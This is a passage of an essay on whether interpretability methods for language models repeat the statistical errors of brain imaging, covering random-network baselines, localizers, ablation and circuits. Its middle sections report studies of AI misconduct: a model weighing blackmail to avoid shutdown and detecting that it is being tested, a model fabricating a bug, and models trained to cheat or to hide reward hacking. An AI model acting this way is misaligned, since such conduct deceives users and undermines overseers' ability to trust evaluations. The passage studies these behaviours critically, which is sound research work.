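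Some directions did have a more general meaning. For about 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested in the novels, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several collections of text.

Later work followed part of this advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used text from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and checked that each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of them. It also studied only neurons that promote one particular next word, whose meaning is less likely to change with context. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur and leaves weaker activations for later research. Mixed text makes a label like "song titles" for neuron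 221 less likely, but the top ten sentences out of 164,246 are still only 0.006% of the text sampled.

The same caution applies to labels that researchers look up instead of making themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows features from open language models with short, automatically generated descriptions and the texts that activate them most. Like Neurosynth, it attaches words to activity automatically and on a large scale, but its users can do more to check a label because they can run new sentences through the model. These should include sentences that fit the label but might not activate the feature, since the texts that activate it most can't reveal such gaps. For example, Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" feature would have looked reliable to anyone who didn't test it on the word "short", which fails to activate it.

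### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a type of analysis common at the time, they found voxels that seemed to respond to the task. They deliberately did not correct for the number of voxels they tested, to show that noise alone can then produce apparent brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) retells this story and argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

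Their equivalent of the salmon is an untrained version of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about language. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance on new sentences.

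Correcting for multiple tests removes the salmon result, because the salmon's voxels contained only noise, but it wouldn't remove the result from an untrained network. An untrained network still transforms each word in a fixed way, so sentences containing "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations, which a classifier can learn to tell apart. The information the classifier uses comes from the words rather than from anything the network has learned.

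Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with random versions of itself instead of with chance. They run the same analysis on each and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A test for sentiment compared BERT with 20 random networks on 1,000 sentences. Classifiers trained on each layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random networks. In a test for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks. Earlier research had also found the best results for parts of speech in the middle layers, so this difference probably reflects something BERT learned.

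The negative result for sentiment is less certain. With 20 random networks, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. If even one random network matches or beats it, p rises to at least 0.095. The later layers of the trained BERT did increasingly well relative to the random networks, and a test with a few hundred of them might have detected a difference. Even so, the classifier's success is only weak evidence that BERT has learned to represent sentiment, since untrained copies can do almost as well.

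### Good labels for features that nobody trained

Heap and colleagues applied the same kind of check to sparse autoencoders and their labels. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made several random versions of each model. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they also replaced every token with new random noise each time it appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to a word.

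They trained autoencoders on each version, labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained model's, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction errors were often similar too. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear gap in label scores.

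These scores may be accurate. A random network still responds differently to different tokens, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the word "bank" appears, and "the word bank" is a correct label for it. The label describes a property of the text that is preserved in the activations.

To see whether the features differed in other ways, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of its total activity that fall on each token, its entropy is:

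H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

A feature that responds only to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few words.

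Training therefore changes the features, but the average label score barely reflects the change. Entropy is also only a rough guide to abstraction, since a meaningless mixture of eight words has the same entropy as a concept that eight words can express. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models and more direct measures of abstraction. Such comparisons gave a clearer result in an earlier study of chess-playing networks, where autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to individual inputs as neatly as words do.

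### A "global workspace" in Claude

Laboratories now use internal features to make claims about what a model is thinking. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), by Anthropic researchers, makes several such claims, with very different kinds of evidence. The title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

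Their method, the Jacobian lens, names a direction after the word it makes the model more likely to say, instead of after the inputs that activate it. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix, J. If h is a list of activations and U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores, then, apart from a rescaling step:

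word scores = U × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. This avoids the error with neuron 221, because the name doesn't depend on a few extreme examples. But it is still a reverse inference to conclude that the model believes something is fake because "fake" appears near the top of the list.

The researchers tested some of these inferences by intervening. When they asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus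 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the "spider" direction took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's layers. If the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that the model finds the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

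In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on eight passages in languages such as Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model misidentified the language and named a French author instead of a Spanish one. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The same active concept affected the answer in some tasks and had little or no effect in others. The intervention was necessary because the lens alone couldn't show which tasks were affected.

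The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in roughly the right places, although no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model how long a line was, and swapping them changed its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work like a global workspace because the model can report them, bring them up on request, reason with them and use them for many purposes, while much routine processing goes on without them. The interventions support most of this, but readers who take the name "global workspace" to mean that the model is conscious are inferring more than the experiments show. Any system that stores intermediate results for later use might have these properties, with or without experience. The researchers take no position on subjective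 experience, and they acknowledge that the model lacks the feedback loops and clearly separate processors described in global workspace theory.

Anthropic also published outside comments on the work, including one by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to those questions. The exchange may have improved the experiments, but it also means the commentary is not an independent check of a finished result.

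### Did Claude know it was being tested?

The same paper uses the lens to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant that reads in a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues interpreted these words as signs that the model was considering blackmail and suspected it was being tested.

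The evidence for the suspicion is stronger because they tested it by intervention. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the test. The share of runs with output describing the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would occur in the runs with the directions removed would be about 1 in 10,000.

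A model with 28 unrelated directions of similar strength removed would be a better control than the unaltered model. Still, the drop in stated suspicion suggests that the ablation worked as intended. In most altered runs, the model continued to refuse on ethical grounds, so its suspicion was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

The claim that the model was considering blackmail rests on activation alone. Any competent reader of those emails would recognise an opportunity for blackmail, and the lens might show "leverage" for that reason. The unaltered model read the same kinds of emails and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so words like "leverage" are a poor sign that it is about to attempt it.

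One of the paper's examples comes from Anthropic's audit of another model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add". The model went on to consider a fabrication, so "fake" is a plausible reading, but the example doesn't show that panic, or anything like it, influenced the decision.

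Searching long transcripts for revealing words also risks chance findings like those in the salmon scan. Taking the top ten words for each of 1,000 tokens at each of 25 layers gives 250,000 places where a word might appear. If dramatic words appeared by chance in only 1 place in 100,000, a researcher would still expect to find two or three. Choosing the words and the places before looking would reduce this risk.

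### Deceptive words in a model trained to cheat

Gurnee and colleagues did choose their words in advance when they studied a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten words at the start of the answer. They made each answer begin with "I", and at that word, deceptive words were common in the model trained to cheat and almost absent in a clean baseline model.

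They describe this as a representation of deceptive intent, but the evidence is again activation without intervention, and two details support a narrower conclusion. The words appeared even when the request gave the model nothing to cheat on, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, so they can help identify a model with this training but not a deceptive answer. The words were also already common after the model had read invented documents about cheating, before it had practised any cheating in the programming tasks, so they may partly reflect the subject of those documents.

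In another example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of these trials, compared with 30% for an earlier version of the model without assistant training. "Damn" never appeared when they asked either version to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the trained model notices its own failure.

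The comparison rules out the concept itself as the cause of "damn", since the concept was present in both conditions. But suppression failed in almost every trial, so the researchers couldn't compare failures with successes. They acknowledge that "damn" might be a response to the instruction alone. Their explanation would be much more convincing if the model suppressed the thought in half of the trials and "damn" appeared only in the other half.

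A training experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on a software bug search in which an agent had invented a bug. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 ethical and reflective words raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained version left its score at 0.25, so the removal doesn't simply make any model less honest. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive, the removal made both versions more deceptive, so the case for a specific effect is weaker there.

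### What researchers can check in a network

Defenders of feature labels can reply that these are problems with particular studies, since networks allow checks that brain imaging does not. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, also consider networks more accessible than brains, but warn that finding that a component has a causal effect doesn't yet explain what it does.

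The clearest advantage interpretability has over fMRI is that researchers can measure base rates. To find out how often a label is right, a researcher can run the model on the relevant kind of text, pick 200 active tokens at random and check whether the concept is present in each. If it is present in 30 of them, the label's precision is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. This measures the posterior directly, without assuming a prior. Poldrack had to estimate the posterior from published studies, and Lieberman and Yarkoni disagreed about the right prior for pain partly because nobody can sample people's mental states in this way.

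Researchers can also repeat an experiment thousands of times and change one direction while leaving the rest of the activations alone, as in the spider experiment. If the behaviour doesn't change, the direction may still contribute to it, because networks often have several routes to the same answer. Méloux and colleagues describe cases in which removing an important component has little effect because others compensate.

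The advantage shrinks when the label describes a state of the model instead of a property of the text. People can tell which of 200 passages mention deception, but they can't tell from reading 200 tokens when the model intended to deceive, so they have nothing reliable to compare the feature with. One way around this is to train a model with a known hidden aim. Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, and never showed them for a baseline model without that training.

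Such models show how often a signal appears when the hidden aim is present, but a researcher also needs to know how often it appears when the aim is absent. Testing many prompts on one clean model doesn't measure this, because another clean model might produce the same words for a different reason. If 30 separately trained clean models all lacked the signal, the false-alarm rate among such models would probably be below 10%. A 10% rate would still be too high for screening if hidden aims are rare. At that rate, if 1% of models had a hidden aim and the signal always revealed it, only about 9% of the models with the signal would have one.

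## Do functional localizers and averaged results hold up in language models?

A functional localizer starts with a function and looks for the units that respond most to it, whereas feature labeling starts with a feature and looks for what activates it. Researchers need localizers even more in language models than in brains, because the units of two separately trained models don't correspond at all. The method has worked fairly well for language and less well for social reasoning and arithmetic, and its results can change when a researcher ranks the units differently.

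### Language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve nonwords from the materials neuroscientists use. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer, used a t-test to compare each unit's activations for sentences and nonwords, and kept the units with the largest t-values in favor of sentences. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all, so its top 1% contains about 1,310. Neuroscientists restrict the search to broad areas of cortex, but here the units could come from anywhere in the network.

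The selected units also responded more to new sentences than to new nonwords. They responded less to scrambled words, arithmetic, computer code and random characters, much as the brain's language regions do. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

The researchers then ablated the units in ten models with up to 13 billion weights. Removing 0.125% of the units (about 160 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B) lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations. Removing the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. With 1% of its language units removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still finished the sentence correctly after losing 1% at random. Scores fell far more for judging grammar and sentiment than for two tests of inference.

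The random control may be too easy to beat. Each layer in these models adds its output to a running total, so position 7 in one layer holds much the same quantity as position 7 in the next. If the selected units occupy the same few positions in many layers, ablating them removes those positions almost completely. A random 1% of units would include any given position in an average of only 0.32 of the 32 layers. A stricter control would use different positions but repeat them across layers in the same pattern as the selected units.

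The experiment also leaves open whether the units matter only for language. In an EPFL news article by Peterse (2025), Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, compares the damaged models to stroke patients who lose language but keep everything else. He says the models could probably still do other things well, but his team had not tested this. The paper's assessment is less optimistic, because a model that can't understand its input will fail any task given in words. The two men with global aphasia could show which abilities they had kept by judging drawings, but a text-only model can't take that kind of test.

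### Social reasoning and arithmetic

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried localizers for two other brain networks. For the Multiple Demand network, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For the network involved in reasoning about minds, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps, the same contrast used to locate the right temporo-parietal junction in people. Ablating the top 1% of units had the predicted effect on mathematics questions in three of ten models, and on questions about characters' beliefs in four.

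Schrimpf and AlKhamissi then took part in a larger test with less favourable results. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied the belief and arithmetic localizers to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. The researchers ablated the top 1% of units and, as controls, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, drawn 15 times. Across six benchmarks, removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the controls did. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones. Removing the units picked by the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance on all three tests of reasoning about minds more than removing those picked by the belief localizer did.

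Two features of the design could explain part of this. A unit at the bottom of a contrast may still respond strongly to easy sums, and a model may need such units for every sum. The belief localizer also has very few stories. Suppose a unit's activations for the two kinds of story differ on average by half a standard deviation. With ten stories of each kind, its expected t-value is only about 1.1. If no unit had any preference, the top 1% would have t-values above roughly 2.6, so chance would often rank units with no preference above this one. With 240 items of each kind, as in the language localizer, its expected t-value would be 5.5. The arithmetic units' effect on social reasoning is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the contrast found units that matter for difficult text in general.

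*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, 1,400 in total, modelled on four kinds of brain-imaging material. In one kind, the two conditions share a story and differ only in the question. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The test question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he gets. For control units, the researchers chose those whose responses differed least between the two conditions.

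They wanted to know whether models use the same units for reasoning about minds and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker implies, as with irony). Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. They then ablated the localized units in 20 models, using eight localizers, and estimated how much accuracy fell. The estimates below pool all models and localizers, and a larger number means a larger fall.

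| Effect of ablating the belief units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on reasoning about minds | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra fall compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Fall on pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra fall compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Fall on general language tests | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Extra fall on pragmatics compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

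The estimates in the second and fourth rows are reliably above zero but small. If they are changes in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, ablating the belief units would lower a model's score on reasoning about minds from 70% to about 64.5%, and ablating the control units would lower it to about 66%. Most of the harm therefore doesn't depend on which units the localizer chose. The estimates in the last two rows are too uncertain to show whether general language ability survived the ablation.

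Only three of the eight localizers produced the extra damage on both kinds of task. The one based on speakers' intentions, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did not, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. Ablation also had a similar effect on an object-tracking test, so some of the shared units may just track what is where in a story. They conclude that the evidence for shared units is "suggestive", which seems about right.

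### Units for grammatical agreement

Localizers may suit narrower functions better, because the researcher can match the two conditions almost perfectly. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, contrasted grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones. They used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 rules of English and tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

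The selection was very stable. When the researchers selected the top 1% of units using each half of the sentences separately, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the rule, compared with 1% by chance. To check that the units weren't just responding to the sentences' templates, they labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap then fell to about 1%.

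Stable selection did not guarantee a large effect on behaviour. Ablating the units lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. But two of the seven models lost 20.91 and 12.72 points, while the other five lost 3.9 on average, including one that lost 0.76. The rules with the most stable units also did not show the largest effects.

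Agreement was the only broad area of grammar where different rules shared many units. It includes matching a verb to its subject ("the keys are"), a determiner to its noun ("these keys") and a pronoun such as "herself" to the person it refers to. Units for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for the other types, and by only 6% to 8% with units for rules outside agreement. Within most other categories that linguists use, the rules shared few units, and no unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 rules. These results are evidence against a general-purpose set of grammar units.

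These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that agreement is a single function. In another control, the researchers swapped a noun or verb for one of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking any rule. The units that responded to this swap overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the lowest overlap between different types of agreement, which was 15%. Some shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word. The researchers also didn't ablate the shared units on their own, so they don't know whether the model relies on them for every type of agreement.

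In a multilingual model, the agreement units overlapped by 10% for Russian and English and by 2% for Chinese and English. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units. This pattern is hard to explain if localizers mostly pick up noise, although related languages also share words and word endings.

### Chinese and English units in 17 models

A bilingual model allows a test that the original language localizer lacked. If Chinese and English depend on separate units, ablating the Chinese units should hurt Chinese more than English, and ablating the English units should hurt English more. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, which can arise because one task is easier to disrupt.

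Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tried this in 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They used 44 matched pairs of Chinese and English sentences, 32 to choose neurons and 12 to test them. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the model's prediction error changes as the activation changes. They then set the top-scoring neurons for one language to zero and measured how much the error rose in each language, compared with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

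Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. In one sentence from Llama 3.1 8B, the average Chinese token became about 44,000 times less probable, while the average token in an English sentence became only 1.6 times less probable. The English neurons were much less specific. In 12 models the difference between the languages could not be told apart from zero, so only five models showed a full double dissociation. Some examples:

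| Model | Extra harm to Chinese from removing Chinese neurons | Extra harm to English from removing English neurons | Double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | No |
| Ministral 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.3 | 0.5 | Yes |

The interaction, a more lenient test, adds the two differences together, and it was significantly positive in all 17 models. This can happen without a double dissociation. Suppose, for example, that removing the Chinese neurons raises the error by 10 in Chinese and 1 in English, while removing the English neurons raises it by 6 in Chinese and 2 in English. The differences are 9 and −4, and their sum is 5. Removing the English neurons harms English more than removing the Chinese neurons does (2 against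 1), but it harms Chinese even more. This would happen if the model's Chinese were more fragile than its English. Comparing with random removals doesn't fully correct for that, because performance in Chinese might hold up when arbitrary neurons are removed and still drop more than performance in English when important ones are.

Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly they fired for one language than for the other. With this ranking, Chinese neurons were specific in seven of the nine models, and English neurons were also specific in seven. Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry "flips", but on these counts it disappeared. Someone who had used only the first ranking might have concluded that models have a special set of Chinese neurons and no English ones.

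### What the ranking decides

The two rankings can disagree because the gradient ranking also takes into account how much each neuron affects the error. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 for Chinese text, and small changes in its activation alter the error at a rate of 0.01. A second neuron has an activation of 1 and a rate of 0.5. The first fires ten times as strongly, but multiplying activation by rate gives 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the gradient ranking puts the second neuron first. Ranking by activation suits a claim about what units respond to, as in fMRI, but the gradient ranking is better for a claim about what the model needs.

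Ranking neurons by gradient also limits what a later ablation can prove. If a researcher picks neurons because the error depends on them, and removing them then raises the error, the result mainly confirms that the gradient was a good approximation of the effect of removal. Testing on new sentences guards against noise in the selection, but some damage to the target function is still almost guaranteed. The more informative result is how little the ablation harms the model's other functions.

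Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on selection elsewhere. When they looked for neurons tuned to number by choosing those whose activity best followed a straight line from 1 to 40, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. When they allowed curves, they found neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. In one model, the neurons that seemed most selective for single concepts separated them by about 6 standard deviations in the data used for selection, but by only about 2 in new data. Measuring selectivity in the data used for selection is circular analysis, which held-out runs prevent in brain localizers. By contrast, a decoder could recover the latitude and longitude of cities from every model's activations without any selection of individual neurons.

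The best evidence for separate sets of units comes from ranking by effect. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item had a twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron as follows:

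score = (activation for the original − activation for the twin) × gradient of the preference for the right answer

In six models of 24 to 123 billion weights, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Replacing one task's neurons with their values for the twin inputs then lowered accuracy on the other tasks:

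| Domain of the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. The average fall was 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, but formal reasoning supplied 20 of the 46 tasks and so 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the within-domain average to 19.1 points. Some tasks are near-duplicates, such as the same sums in digits and in words, but the pattern held in every domain and every model, so near-duplicates in arithmetic can't account for all of it.

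Han and colleagues tested Schrimpf's guess that a model can lose its language units and still reason. The damaged models mostly reasoned as before but made grammatical mistakes. This does not contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that damaged models produced gibberish, because the two papers use different methods to select what they call "language units". The model has to read both versions of a pair such as "the key is" and "the keys are", so subtracting one from the other cancels whatever it needs to read any sentence. Comparing sentences with nonwords would keep much of it.

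### Units have no shared address

Group analyses of brains match tissue across people by its position in a template, which is an imperfect guide. Unit numbers in separately trained networks don't provide even this rough correspondence. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes their numbers but not what the network computes. Because training starts from random weights, nothing makes neuron 221 in one model resemble neuron 221 in another. Averaging the two would be like averaging a voxel in one person's visual cortex with a randomly chosen voxel in someone else's brain.

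A researcher could instead match neurons by what they do. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They correlated the activity of each neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts that responded to the same inputs. These neurons tended to have a clear interpretation, so a researcher who studies only easily interpreted neurons will overestimate how much two models have in common.

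Learned features seem to recur more often than neurons. Paulo and Belrose matched 30% to 42% of them between two autoencoders, but they trained both on the same model, so their figure doesn't show how many features two models share. The low figure for neurons also doesn't mean that the models contain different information, because two networks can contain the same information mixed differently across their units, as in the earlier example of rotated directions.

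Each model therefore needs its own localization, and comparisons between models can't match units by number. For each model, Han and colleagues counted the neurons that each pair of tasks shared, then checked whether the pairs ranked in a similar order in the other models. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, where 1 means identical order. Even if two models had no matching neurons, addition could share more neurons with subtraction than with judging emotions in both. The older GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

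Layer depth is also an unreliable guide to where an intervention will work. Wu and colleagues added the direction for a concept such as "Paris" to the activations of five Qwen3 models, at a fixed strength and two thirds of the way through each network. The share of concepts that passed their tests varied erratically across the models, from 25% to 88%. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. The best layer was about four fifths of the way through all five models, so the fixed layer was too early in each, but the best strength varied.

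### One circuit for many prompts

Averaging over prompts raises a problem even within a single model. In the best-known example, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that has occurred only once. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name.

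That 87% is an average over many sentences, and it could hide large differences between them. The average would be the same if the circuit gave 150% of the normal preference on half of the sentences and 24% on the other half. Averaging can also make a circuit's membership misleading. Suppose head A raises the preference by 2 on half of the prompts and does nothing on the rest, while head B raises it by 2 only on the prompts where head A does nothing. Each has an average effect of 1, so both enter the circuit, and the diagram shows them working together even though they never do so on any prompt. Averaging brain scans across a group creates the same illusion when the positions of neighbouring regions vary from person to person.

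Testing an average on new prompts shows whether it is reproducible, but not whether each prompt relies on the same units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found nearly the same units with each half of their sentence set, but they would have found the same overlap if each sentence had relied on a different tenth of those units.

Some evidence suggests that location depends on the prompt. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models, each on English and one of 15 other languages. When a model judged an English sentence alone, the neurons that resolved its grammar were most active in the middle layers. When a translation into the other language came first, the activity moved to the last layers. A localizer that mixed both kinds of prompt would identify two sites for grammar, while one that used only English sentences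 would miss the one in the last layers.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts of the Mary and John task in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2. They found no single circuit for the task in any of these models, because differently worded templates led to systematically different mechanisms. The prompts fell into families with similar circuits, and the researchers propose describing one circuit per family. This resembles precision imaging, which maps each brain separately before looking for what the maps share. But a model has no natural number of families, so the researcher has to decide how similar two prompts' circuits must be to put the prompts in the same family.

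### The same algorithm in different heads

Other results suggest that a model's overall algorithm is more stable than the set of components that carry it out. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through training on 300 billion tokens. Individual heads took on roles in the Mary and John task and later lost them to other heads, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also acquired these roles after similar amounts of text. Issam and colleagues cite another study in which models trained separately on different languages developed overlapping circuits for the task.

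This is good evidence against treating a list of heads as the explanation. A list that is correct for one saved version of a model may be wrong for the next, although the same description could still fit both. However, Tigges and colleagues looked for roles that earlier work on GPT-2 had already defined, in models that share an architecture and training data, so other ways of solving the task would have been harder to see.

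The same set of heads can also keep working on prompts where the original explanation implies they should fail. Nainani and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 versions of the sentence in which both names occur more than once, so that looking for the repeated name should no longer work. The original circuit still performed well, using all of its heads and some additional connections. This suggests that the circuit included the right components for these prompts but that the explanation of what they compute was incomplete.

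The findings of Tigges and Franco can both be true, since "find the repeated name and copy the other one" could describe several mechanisms. A looser description fits more models and prompts but is less informative about each. A researcher can make such a claim stricter by stating in advance which wording should make the algorithm fail, then checking prompt by prompt whether the model fails there too.

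## Does locating a capability show where to change it?

Researchers often want to locate a capability so that they can change it. If they knew which part of a language model stores a piece of false information, or which part makes its answers truthful, they could try to correct the information or make the model more truthful by adjusting only that part. This assumes that the part where researchers find a capability also controls it. Neuroscientists have often assumed the same about brain regions that become active during a task, and studying patients with damage to those regions is one way to check.

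### An active region that patients can lose

The anterior cingulate cortex, whose upper part was the focus of the dispute over pain, also becomes active when people have to choose between conflicting responses. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "yellow" in red ink and has to say "red". According to an influential theory, the cingulate detects the conflict and activates the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, which resolves it. The scans fit the theory well. *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict* (Boschin, Brkic and colleagues, 2016) describes studies in which high cingulate activity on one trial predicted better handling of conflict on the next.

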